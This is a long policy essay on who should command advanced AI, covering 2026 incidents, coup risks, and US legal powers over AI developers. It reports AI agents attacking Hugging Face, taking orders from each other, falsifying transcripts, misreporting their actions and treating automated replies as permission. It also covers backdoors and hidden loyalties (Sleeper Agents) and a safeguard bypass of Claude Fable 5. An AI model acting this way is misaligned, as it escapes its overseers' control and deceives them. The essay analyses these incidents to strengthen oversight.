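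On 28 September OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within scope and authorisation. In some tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done. This case matters more for ordinary use than the July attack does, because OpenAI was preparing to put the model into its main products.

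GPT-6.1 Astra had also become less likely to give up before finishing a task. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reported Jain's view that it is hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles. Commanders would face the always/never dilemma again, because a system that stops whenever it is unsure will fail them in a war, but a persistent one may treat the limits on its orders as an obstacle. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by 19 November, when Zvi Mowshowitz discussed it in his AI newsletter. AISI's December test measured how well that model could break into a network, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI has fixed the problem.

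### Orders from the wrong source

Missile crews check codes to confirm that an order is genuine, but AI agents take instructions as text, and during the July attack they took many of them from one another. One agent, which nobody had put in charge, sent out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that accepted them often passed on parts of the work. When Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random, nine had received assignments that traced back to that agent. One researcher pointed out that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they complied.

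In AISI's simulation, GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before attacking. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and the model sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A human subordinate might also have taken such a vague answer as approval. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked for permission, so Astra's requests are some progress.

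Even so, the system should not decide whether it has permission. Missile crews can't launch without the codes that come with the order, and an AI project could impose a similar limit with separate software that opens a network connection only after the right people have approved it.

An order can also come from the right people but rest on false information. Anthropic has reported four incidents in which its Claude models reached real systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic then used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts flagged by a first scan and found no other case as serious. This suggests such incidents are rare, provided Claude is good at spotting its own misconduct.

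AISI's own agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs, according to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried*, and AISI could not be certain when the agents understood that they were acting in the real world. The programmer Simon Willison found the behaviour unsurprising, because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and disabled their filters. That setup limits what we can infer from the incident about models in normal use. But officials who give a system real access can't count on it to recognise that its actions are real.

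### Faster than people can supervise

Over about five days in July, the agents sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files, roughly ten a minute. Wijk and colleagues could not read them all, so they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack, at a cost of about $400,000 in computing credits. The model often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was studying, and the investigators could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. A government with thousands of agents would also struggle to find a supervisor that was both trustworthy and fast enough to keep up with them.

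The records may be unreliable. Agents had falsified entries in at least 96 of the transcripts, though the cases the investigators found were small experiments. Anyone who wants to make sure a system follows its orders needs a log that the system cannot change.

Speed does not fully explain why OpenAI failed to prevent the July attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI's models had been setting up unauthorised message boards since May, and that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible only when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that they no longer worked.

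OpenAI reacted faster on 20 September, when an agent in training got online despite restrictions meant to prevent it. Monitoring software raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. In July, the agents could run their own programs on Hugging Face's servers about eleven hours after their first successful break-in there. A response as quick as September's could have interrupted them. But most of the September delay came after the alarm, so better monitoring alone would not remove it.

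Attacks are also getting faster. In AISI's December test, GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours to gain control of the network, while GPT-6 Astra took 42.6. A median run with the newer model cost $168, so someone could launch a thousand attempts at once for about $168,000. The simulated network had no human defenders, and a capable security team might well have slowed or stopped the attack. If an AI system can do serious damage before people can meet and decide what to do, software has to be able to halt it without waiting for them.

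### Whom should the system obey?

Suppose engineers solved these problems and a system did exactly what its commander wanted. People would still disagree about whether it should.

One argument for having AI systems fully obey the lawful commander is that voters can remove a president but not the engineers who decided during training which orders a model would refuse. If those engineers work for a private company, the company can in effect veto national policy based on its own opinions. This worry is part of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

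A refusal could also come at a critical moment. Presidents have ordered military strikes without a vote in Congress, and lawyers still argue about which were legal. A model trained to refuse unlawful orders might have only seconds to decide whether a strike is legal. An enemy who understood how it decided could get it to refuse a legitimate order by feeding it false evidence that the order was a crime.

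Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) give the main argument against full obedience in *AI-Enabled Coups*. Someone who wants to seize power today needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some coups fail because they won't. If AI systems that obeyed every order did those people's work, that protection would be gone. Full obedience to the lawful commander also assumes that the commander stays lawful. A president who refused to leave after losing an election might still have all the codes needed to command the systems.

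Under American military law, soldiers should presume that an order is lawful unless it is plainly illegal. An AI model that refused only plainly illegal orders would therefore just meet the standard set for soldiers, and one that obeyed every order would fall short of it.

A model's behavior after it refuses an order matters as much as the refusal. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for Claude, which describes how the company wants its models to behave. Under the constitution, Claude should refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately, but it should also not deceive or sabotage the people who oversee it. A government could still shut down or retrain a model that followed these rules, or give the job to someone else. A model that actively resisted these steps would be far more dangerous, because it would also resist when it was wrong.

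The events of 2026 give little reason to rely on refusal as a safeguard. Most of the agents that could have joined the July attack did, although they could recognise that it was wrong. A commander can also lie to a model. Anthropic's testers mistakenly told Claude that it was in a simulation, and a president planning a coup could deliberately tell a model the same thing. And whoever holds the weights can try to train a model not to refuse.

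A short list of required refusals, written by the legislature rather than a company, seems the most defensible compromise. Congress could require any model in the chain of command to decline orders to interfere with an election or to hide its work from the courts. A refused order would go to a human officer, who would have to decide whether to carry it out by other means. The model would always have to obey an order to halt.

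Supporters of full obedience could reply that even a short list needs interpreting, and that judges should do the interpreting. Their case is strongest in a war with a foreign enemy, where the law is often unclear and a delay could lead to deaths. It is much weaker at home, because it's hard to think of an emergency in which a government would need AI systems to act against its own citizens before any person could review the order.

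### Loyalties hidden in training

Everyone in this dispute needs to know whom a model obeys. A hidden loyalty is a tendency, acquired in training, to serve someone other than the official commander under certain conditions. A company insider could plant one, and so could a spy who got the right material into the training data. It could go unnoticed for years. If AI systems did most of the research, one of them might also pass its loyalty on to its successors.

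Nothing in the investigation of the July attack suggests that the agents were secretly serving someone. They were trying to get a passing score. But researchers have shown that a behaviour planted in a model can survive attempts to remove it. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour, and training against examples that provoked it could teach a model to hide it better. The researchers had planted this behaviour themselves, and it was much simpler than loyalty to a person. In October 2025, AISI reported on work with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute suggesting that poisoning training data may be easier than researchers had believed.

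Tests can reveal a hidden loyalty but can't rule one out. OpenAI cautions in its safety documentation for GPT-6 Astra that observing no failures does not establish reliability. Testers would have to find the condition that triggers the loyalty, and a model that recognised the test might behave well until it ended.

If models were allowed to refuse orders, one with a hidden loyalty could pass off sabotage as a legal objection. If a model declined to help defend a port against a foreign navy, for example, officials would struggle to tell which it was. A fully obedient model, on the other hand, would obey anyone who had secretly taken its commander's place. Under either rule, the government would need a complete record of what went into the model and who changed it, along with checks by people and models from outside the team that built it. It could require these from the start of training,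 but if it took over a finished model, it would have to rely on whatever records the developer had kept.

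## Is command safer with the state, with companies or with several holders?

If a superintelligence reliably followed orders, the main danger would come from the people who gave them. Aschenbrenner wants those people to be government officials. His critics would rather leave the system with companies, divide control among several holders, or not build it at all. Most of them share his fear that one person could use it to take over a country, but they disagree about which arrangement makes that least likely.

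### The argument for the state

Aschenbrenner's argument for state command in *Situational Awareness* has three premises. First, he claims that superintelligence will be a decisive military power. He expects it to make the entire American arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s and thinks that a lead of a few months could decide a war. Second, he argues that no chief executive should hold such power alone, and he asks readers to imagine Elon Musk with final command of the nuclear arsenal. Third, he claims that only the state has institutions with a record of restraining whoever controls the most powerful weapons. He calls this a Burkean argument, after Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century politician who trusted long-standing institutions more than newly designed ones. Aschenbrenner points out that the American military could already seize power, but that courts, laws and officers who would refuse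 an illegal order have kept it in check.

The military premise is open to dispute, because many technologies are essential in war without being weapons. Armies need electricity, steel and computers, yet governments mostly buy these from private suppliers and keep secret only the last steps that turn them into a missile or a submarine. AI might be a similar general input. A military would combine a commercial model with its own secret data and tools, which an enemy with the same model would lack. Aschenbrenner's own 2024 figures gave this view some support. GPT-4 alone solved about 2% of the problems in a software engineering test, but another company's software for helping a model work through a task raised the score to between 14 and 23%.

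More recent evidence favours Aschenbrenner. In AISI's December test, models took over a hardened network without being given a plan, so they already had much of the skill that a military would want. The comparison with electricity also leaves out theft. A spy who steals a model's weights needs only chips to use them, while stolen blueprints for a power station are no use until the station is built. Even so, a system that could win a war could also write software and design medicines, so a government with exclusive command would have to decide who else could use it. Aschenbrenner expects private companies to develop the civilian uses once the most dangerous period is over.

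Hardly anyone in this debate wants a chief executive to have sole command. Sam Altman said in March 2026 that it "might be better if building AGI were a government project", according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*. But regulators, directors, shareholders and rival companies could limit what a chief executive does. Aschenbrenner's conclusion follows only if those limits would fail and the limits on the state would work.

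### Armies depend on people

The state's record with armies is good partly because armies need so many people. In April 1961, four retired French generals seized Algiers to stop President de Gaulle from giving up Algeria. De Gaulle appealed to the troops by radio, and so many conscripts refused to follow the rebels that the revolt collapsed within days. In South Korea on 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Some of the soldiers and their commanders were deliberately slow to act, and 190 members got into the chamber and voted to end martial law less than three hours after Yoon had announced it.

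If AI systems replaced soldiers, analysts and police, a president would have as much force as before without most of the people who could refuse an illegal order. Aschenbrenner worries about this in companies, but his reasoning also applies to a president. He still counts officers who refuse illegal orders among the state's safeguards.

His other safeguards also depend on people. A court needs someone to enforce its rulings, and the US marshals who do this for federal courts work for the executive branch. Congress can cut off a project's money, but this would matter less if the project earned its own. An election removes a president only if the officials and soldiers around him accept the result.

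Supporters of state command can reply that AI hasn't replaced the infantry, and that a government could legally require people in key posts even after machines could do the work. They can add that automation would also weaken the checks inside companies, which have fewer to begin with. A company has no voters or courts of its own, and OpenAI's board was unable to keep Altman out for even a week after dismissing him. The state's record is therefore still a reason to prefer it to a chief executive acting alone, but it is a much weaker reason to trust one president with an automated army.

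### How a small group could seize power

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, which the research organisation Forethought published in 2025, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe how AI could let a few people, or even one, take over an established democracy. They identify three sources of danger:

- **Open loyalty.** A head of state or a commander could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that answer only to him.
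- **Secret loyalty.** The leader of an AI project could build hidden loyalty to himself into systems that others use, such as military robots that pass every security test and later take part in a coup.
- **Exclusive access.** A few insiders could keep the best systems for themselves and use them to design weapons, plan strategy, persuade people and break into computers.

A company coup might start with exclusive access to a powerful model. Suppose a project automates its research and gets months ahead of its rivals. Its leaders delay the release of their best model, and few employees know what it can do because AI is doing most of the work. The leaders use it to win allies, discredit opponents and find weaknesses in military networks. Eventually they need force, and could get it by turning the army's automated systems to their side or by building their own. A president would need far fewer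 steps, since he already commands an army and might only need to get rid of the people who would object.

Davidson and his co-authors want AI projects to write and enforce rules against helping with a coup, audit their systems for secret loyalties and share their best models with several outside groups. They want governments to set principles for their own use of advanced AI, oversee the projects more closely and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

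Using several suppliers and building rules into the systems protect against different people. If a chief executive corrupted his own company's models, an army that also used another company's models would still have some it could trust. Several suppliers would be much less help against a president who openly commanded all the systems. Built-in rules would matter more in that case, but only if the president could not order someone to retrain the systems. Sharing the best models also adds risk, because every new user could misuse or leak them.

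Someone who used AI to stage a coup would also make it easier for a misaligned AI to take over. The plotters would have to give their AI systems wide powers, and they could hardly ask outsiders to check those systems first. People who mainly fear losing control of AI therefore also have a reason to prevent coups.

### One project or several

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Hadshar and Davidson consider whether Western countries should merge their AGI projects. A merger would end the race between Western companies, but regulation might also slow that race, and competitors have some reason to examine each other's systems and publish safety research.

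The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. If the West pooled its chips, it might get far enough ahead to slow down when AI reached human level, which is when Hadshar and Davidson think a pause would be most valuable. But China might respond by merging its own projects or by blockading Taiwan to slow the West down. A government that had justified the merger as necessary to beat China would also find it politically hard to pause.

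Security is just as uncertain. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and could rely on the government's best protection. But it would also attract more serious attacks, perhaps earlier. If it grew larger than all the separate projects combined, spies would also have more people and buildings to target.

Hadshar and Davidson are more confident that a merger would concentrate power. The merged project would have no Western rival with the expertise and the motive to expose misconduct, and no competitor to push it to sell its best systems to the public. The president could also work more closely with one project than with five. They tentatively conclude that a merger would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. But they stress how unsure they are, and they think anyone who is very confident that a merger would be good is mistaken.

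Their verdict depends partly on their estimate that misaligned AI has a less than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, which they say is lower than many people's estimates. The higher the chance, the stronger the case for a merger, because each extra project is another opportunity to build something nobody can control. If five projects each had an independent 5% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one did would be about 23%. The projects would probably share methods and mistakes, which would lower that figure, and a single project racing against China might take more risks than any of the five. But anyone who thinks loss of control is likely and a coup is not could reasonably reach the opposite verdict. Some people favour a merger because they expect government bureaucracy to slow the work down, although most supporters of a national project want it to go faster.

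How a government sets up the projects may matter more than how many there are. Forethought suggests that a merged project could do only the first stage of training and the safety tests, then share models slightly behind its best with private companies, which would adapt and sell them. For several projects, it suggests that the government could require a central body's approval for any training run that would produce a much more capable model. The leading developer might also have to sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. A government could repeal any of these rules, and a merged project might ignore them once it was powerful enough.

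Several governments could also share a project. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) examines this option, and one of its notes, *An international project to develop AGI*, includes a draft treaty. One reason to consider sharing is that the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government, a possibility raised in Forethought's *AGI and World Government*. If only one country ran that project, people everywhere else would live under a government they had no part in choosing.

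### A company with shareholders everywhere

Nick Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes that one or more companies build AGI and that people and governments around the world, including America's rivals, be able to buy shares. The US government would regulate the companies but promise not to nationalise them. It could inspect or stop the project and block a dangerous model, while the companies would hold the weights and decide how to use them within the law. Bostrom describes the result as a kind of dual veto.

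He has several ideas for making a president keep that promise. Property law is long established, and politicians and business leaders who owned shares would lose money if the government seized the company. The company could also put some of its data centres in other countries. The most ambitious idea is to give each of a group of countries a cryptographic key, so that the American data centres would run only as long as enough of those countries sent signed messages.

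Bostrom also argues that his model is fairer than an American national project, which would exclude 95.8% of the world's population. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything. He estimates that global share ownership has a Gini coefficient between 0.90 and 0.92. An American project would have a coefficient of 0.96 even if every American had an equal stake.

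These scores measure how widely people share the profits and influence, not who could stop an abuse. In Bostrom's example, ordinary shares carry one vote and the most powerful class carries 1,000. If the founders owned 1% of the company, all in that class, and everyone else held ordinary shares, the founders would have 91% of the votes. Bostrom offers the numbers only as an illustration and would like voting rights to be widely distributed. But a few people already hold controlling stakes in Alphabet and Meta, and founders of an AGI company would probably want the same.

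The foreign keys raise the always/never dilemma again. They might stop a president from seizing the company, but no president would want to depend on a defence system that other countries could switch off. Shareholding also has a drawback, because officials who would lose money from a seizure would also lose money if the government banned the company's best product.

Bostrom accepts that if AI improved very quickly, ordinary regulation could not keep up, and the company and the government would have to work unusually closely together, perhaps in a formal partnership. He intends his model mainly for the period before full superintelligence. It is most persuasive for that period because it is close to how the industry already works and a government could start with modest changes.

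### Free markets or public seizure

In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), Adam Thierer rejects every form of state ownership. He wrote in June, after Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the government own half of the large AI companies and Trump administration officials discussed taking stakes in them. Thierer sees markets as a way to discover which ideas work. He argues that officials who co-owned AI systems would have to choose which companies and technical approaches to support, and he expects competition and free speech to suffer. He would address the risks through broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

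His argument applies to safety as well as products. Nobody yet knows how to keep a superintelligence under control, so it would be risky to let one project choose a method and stop everyone else from trying others. He is also right to be suspicious of partial ownership. A half share would give the government income, votes and a financial reason to protect companies it is supposed to regulate, but it would not by itself give the government custody of any model weights. But markets offer little protection once a system can decide a war, because a company about to seize power would no longer need customers.

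The journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, wants the government to seize the AI companies and pay their owners nothing. He argues that a few untrustworthy executives control a weapon of mass destruction, and he calls control of it a "sovereignty question" that the public must win. He notes that a senior researcher at Anthropic puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. If a company's own staff believe that, it is hard to argue that the public should have no say in what it builds.

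Seizure would put the President in the executives' place unless Congress also decided who else had to agree to the system's use. Ackerman is alarmed that the industry is embedding itself in what he calls the "Security State", but the armed forces and intelligence agencies would be among the most likely to hold any weights the government seized. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) make a milder case in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*. They want the public to take over the two companies if investors lose faith in them, and to align the models with democratic values rather than profit. Their plan would be easier to carry out, but it covers companies in financial trouble, and a company close to superintelligence would probably have plenty of investors.

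Some executives take the threat of nationalisation seriously. Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, said in June that he had been warning other technology leaders for six months that "we're going to be nationalized" (Fortune, 2026).

### No superintelligence for anyone

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) thinks the argument over who should command superintelligence wrongly assumes that someone could. He defines AGI as a system that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and he believes a superhuman version would be impossible to control. Any president, company or alliance that won the race would then lose power to the system. He would let companies build powerful tools that lack at least one of those properties, which he thinks could deliver most of what people want from AI.

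He proposes legal limits on how much compute anyone may use to train or run a model, enforced partly through special features in the chips. Developers of the most dangerous systems would be liable for any harm, even if they had been careful. He thinks governments could enforce the limits because only a few companies make the specialised chips. Barnett and Scher's plan for an international halt relies on a similar ability to stop work everywhere.

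Even under a ban on superintelligence, governments would need the power to inspect large data centres and stop illegal training runs, but they would not need to hold any weights or direct a model's use. An official who abused those powers could harm a company or favour a rival, which is far less dangerous than misusing a superintelligence. The hardest problem is cheating. If researchers found ways to build the same system with less compute, governments would have to keep lowering the compute limit, and the first country to break the rules in secret might face no competitor. People who think superintelligence is uncontrollable will accept that risk more readily than those who think one country could use it to dominate the rest.

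### Who could misuse it, and who could stop them?

The table compares these arrangements, on the assumption that the system follows orders.

| Arrangement | Who could misuse it alone | Who could stop that person | How much racing it invites |
|---|---|---|---|
| One leading company, lightly regulated | Its chief executive, or an insider with access | The board or the government, if they find out in time | A lot, as other companies and countries try to catch up |
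| One state project | The President, or a project leader whom nobody watches closely | Officers, Congress and the courts, while people still do the work | None between Western companies, but probably more with China |
| Several companies that the state can inspect and stop | A chief executive, using his own company's system | The regulator, with help from rivals that have similar systems | A lot, unless the regulator slows all of them |
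| Bostrom's model with a single company | Its chief executive or controlling shareholders | The government and perhaps foreign key-holders | Somewhat less, if other countries trust American promises |
| One project shared by several governments | The leader of the country that has the weights | Partners with their own staff and a way to shut the system down | Less between partners, but outsiders may still race |
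| No superintelligence | Anyone who builds one in secret | Inspectors who detect the compute it needs | Little, as long as governments trust the inspections |

A state project protects well against a reckless chief executive but poorly against a reckless president. With several inspected companies, no single person controls every advanced system, but this helps only while the systems are about equally strong. If automated research put one company a year ahead, its rivals might be unable to resist it, and having five companies would be little safer than having one. A regulator should therefore watch the gap between the leader and the rest more closely than the number of companies. The rule that would make the leader sell older weights would help narrow this gap, though it would also give thieves more places to steal weights from.

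Several inspected companies are therefore the better choice as long as the government can keep the gap small. If it can't, the case for a state project becomes much stronger. Under either arrangement, someone must decide how to use the system in war. An elected government has a much better claim to do so than a company, so most of these arrangements need checks on the head of state.

### Checks on a secret project

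The Manhattan Project's worst leaks came from Soviet agents, not from Congress, so it is weak support for the usual objection that members of Congress will leak a secret weapon if they are told about it. American law already has a compromise for the CIA's covert operations, which lets the President inform only eight leaders of Congress, drawn from both parties, in extraordinary circumstances.

But leaders who are informed may be unable to act. In 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, one of the few members of Congress who knew about a secret surveillance programme, sent Vice President Dick Cheney a handwritten letter saying he could not properly evaluate it because he was not allowed to consult his staff or a lawyer. He kept a sealed copy. For an AI project, Congress could require that a few cleared technical experts advise the leaders. It could also make the project's funding expire every few months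 unless the leaders approved more. A president would object that the leaders might cut off a vital project during a war, and Congress could allow one short emergency extension to address this.

People can't sue over a secret they don't know about, and judges often defer to the government on military matters. In 1953 the Supreme Court let the air force withhold a report on a B-29 bomber crash from the widows of three civilians killed in it. None of the justices read the report. The report, which became public decades later, described maintenance failures and contained little that looked like a military secret.

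A specialised court can avoid some of these difficulties. Since 1978 a secret court has approved foreign intelligence surveillance, and it can act without a member of the public suing first. But it usually hears only the government's side, and in 2011 one of its judges complained that officials had substantially misdescribed a major programme for the third time in under three years. A court that supervised an AI project would therefore need its own technical staff and direct access to records that the project could not alter.

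The Senate could confirm the project's leaders, as *Situational Awareness* suggests, and an inspector general could investigate them. The President can undermine both checks because he can dismiss people who resist him. Within a week of returning to office in January 2025, Trump fired about 17 inspectors general. A federal judge later ruled that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them. Criminal law does not deter a president much either. The Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that former presidents have broad immunity for official acts, and a sitting president can pardon subordinates for federal crimes.

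Federal judges are harder to remove, so Congress could require a warrant before the government used the system against people inside the United States. Software would keep those uses locked until a judge supplied a code. Officials might object that a judge would be too slow during a cyberattack on the power grid, so the law could let the system defend networks immediately and require a judge to review its actions within a day. A president might also claim that Congress cannot limit his powers as commander-in-chief. That claim would be weaker at home than in a foreign war, because Congress has restricted the army's role in domestic law enforcement since 1878.

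The lock would be useless if the President could order its engineers to remove it, so someone outside his chain of command would have to maintain it or hold part of what the system needs to run. That is a good reason to leave some custody with a company or another independent body, even if the government alone commands the system in war.

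## What legal powers could a government use to take over an AI project?

The United States has no law specifically for taking over an AI developer. A president would have to use laws that Congress wrote for arms factories, foreign enemies, patents and atomic secrets. Most of the powers below let the government stop something or buy something, and few would let it hold a model's weights or direct what the model does. In 2026, officials used or threatened to use three of these powers against Anthropic.

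| Legal power | Inspect | Stop | Hold weights and compute | Direct use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Yes, by demanding information | Indirectly, by giving compute to others | No | Partly, through priority orders |
| Selective Service Act, section 18 | After a seizure | After a seizure | Perhaps, if a model counts as an "article" | Perhaps |
| Emergency economic powers | Records of foreign dealings | Dealings with foreigners | Only a foreign attacker's property | No |
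| Export controls | Partly, through licence applications | Foreign access, and sometimes all access in practice | No | No |
| Secrecy orders on inventions | No | Publication only | No | No |
| Restricted data rule | Nuclear information only | Spread of nuclear information | Perhaps, if the weights contain it | No |
| Procurement pressure | If the company agrees | The government's own use | If the company agrees | If the company agrees |
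| A new act of Congress | Yes | Yes | Yes, with payment | Yes, with payment |

### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in September 1950, early in the Korean War. Its main surviving parts are Title I, which lets the President make companies accept government contracts and put them ahead of other work, and Title III, which lets him pay companies to expand production (Congressional Research Service, *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, 2026). Presidents often use the Act to spend money. In October 2026, for example, Trump invoked it to put $150 million into petrol and diesel production, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act*.

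A priority order is a purchase the seller can't decline. A government could use one to get a developer's model or a cloud company's chips ahead of other customers. Allocation is a stronger power because it lets the President decide who gets materials, services and facilities. He might reserve a data centre for a national project, leaving its usual tenant short of compute. Before controlling how the civilian market distributes a material, he has to find that it is scarce and essential to defence, and that the government can't meet its needs in a less disruptive way.

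The Commerce Department's rules let a company refuse an order for something it doesn't supply and, in most cases, for something it makes only for its own use. A developer that kept its strongest model in-house could cite both exceptions. The department could rewrite the rules, but a court might have to decide whether the power to make a company sell its product includes the power to make it build a different one, such as a model without its usual restrictions. A company that wilfully disobeys an order faces a fine of only $10,000, though its managers could go to prison for a year and the government can ask a court to enforce the order.

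The Act also lets the President demand information. In October 2023, Joe Biden issued an order that used this power to make developers report their largest training runs, but Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The original Act also allowed the President to requisition property for defence, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. Section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948 still contains a seizure power. The President can order goods that Congress has authorised exclusively for the armed forces, and if the company refuses, he can take over its plant and run it, as long as he pays fair compensation. This is the closest current law comes to a power to nationalise a developer, but Congress wrote it for factories and mines. For it to apply to an AI developer, a judge would have to accept that model weights are "articles or materials" and that the developer's offices are a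 plant.

Most of the Defense Production Act is also temporary. Those provisions lapsed on 30 September 2025, and Congress revived them only in November, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). On 2 September 2026 Trump signed the temporary funding law described in the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee's (2026) draft of that law extends the provisions until 11 December 2026, when government funding also runs out.

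In April a House committee voted 41–0 for a bill that would extend the Act to 2031 but allow priority orders only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. In June, Representative Warren Davidson tried to add the same reform to the annual defence bill through his *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33*. The restriction may be weaker than it looks, since the President declares national emergencies himself.

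### Emergency powers and the Fable 5 suspension

Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, the President can declare an emergency over an unusual threat that comes largely from abroad, then block transactions involving property in which foreigners have an interest. He can confiscate property only during armed hostilities or after an attack, and only from foreigners who took part. Under the Act, he could freeze a foreign investor's stake in an AI developer or cut off the developer's foreign customers, but he couldn't take an American company from its American owners.

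Export law was quicker. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 as a public version of its Mythos 5 model, with safeguards against use in cyberattacks. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that a researcher at Amazon found a way around the safeguards and that Amazon's chief executive told officials about it.

On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's Dario Amodei, demanding that the company get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model and threatening criminal and civil penalties (The Straits Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*). The rule covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The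 company could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening.

Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds in the letter: a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies, and a rule about items that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

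Both grounds are open to challenge. The department had never treated an AI model as a controlled technology. In three opinions since 2009, it had advised companies that letting foreigners use software remotely is not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which would be unnecessary if it already had that power. The rule on military intelligence applies only to particular countries, but Lutnick's order applied to every country. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued, arguing that Lutnick had exceeded his authority.

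Anthropic argued that the technique had exposed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reported that more than 80 security executives and experts asked the government to lift the order. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted some trusted users of Mythos 5. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reported that four days later the department lifted the controls on both models.

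One letter based on disputed authority took a leading model off the market within hours, because Anthropic obeyed before any court had reviewed the letter. But Lutnick gained no custody of the weights and no say in what the models did, and Anthropic's American staff could continue their research. A company building superintelligence only for internal use would have no customers to cut off, so the same letter would mainly deprive it of its foreign researchers.

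### Secrecy orders and restricted data

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office can order an inventor to keep an invention secret if publication would harm national security. The order normally lasts a year, but officials can renew it, and the inventor can claim compensation. Thousands of these orders are in force. They would be of little use against a frontier developer, which usually keeps its best methods secret instead of applying for patents.

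The "restricted data" rule in atomic law is much broader. It covers information about designing nuclear weapons and producing the material for them, and it applies from the moment someone has the idea, even if that person has never worked for the government. Lawyers call such information "born secret". In 1979 the government used the rule to get a court order stopping the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after others published similar material, so no higher court decided whether the rule is compatible with free speech.

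If a model could produce accurate bomb designs, the Energy Department might argue that its weights contain restricted data and that only people with clearance may hold them. This is an ingenious way to take custody of a model, but it is untested, and a company could avoid it by removing the model's nuclear knowledge. Congress could create a similar category for dangerous AI research. That would be harder to enforce than the restricted data rule was in 1946, when the government employed or paid most of the people who knew the secrets.

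### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A government can also try to get what it wants from an AI company by being its customer. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes.

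In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened either to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic comply or to blacklist the company as a supply chain risk. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, replied that the threats contradicted each other, because using the Act implied that Claude was essential to national security, while blacklisting the company implied that Claude endangered it. Hegseth chose the blacklist, so the dispute did not settle whether the Act can force a developer to change its model.

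The Pentagon relied on two separate laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, and the courts disagreed. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found one designation unlawful. She wrote that officials had wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising the government, as quoted in ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

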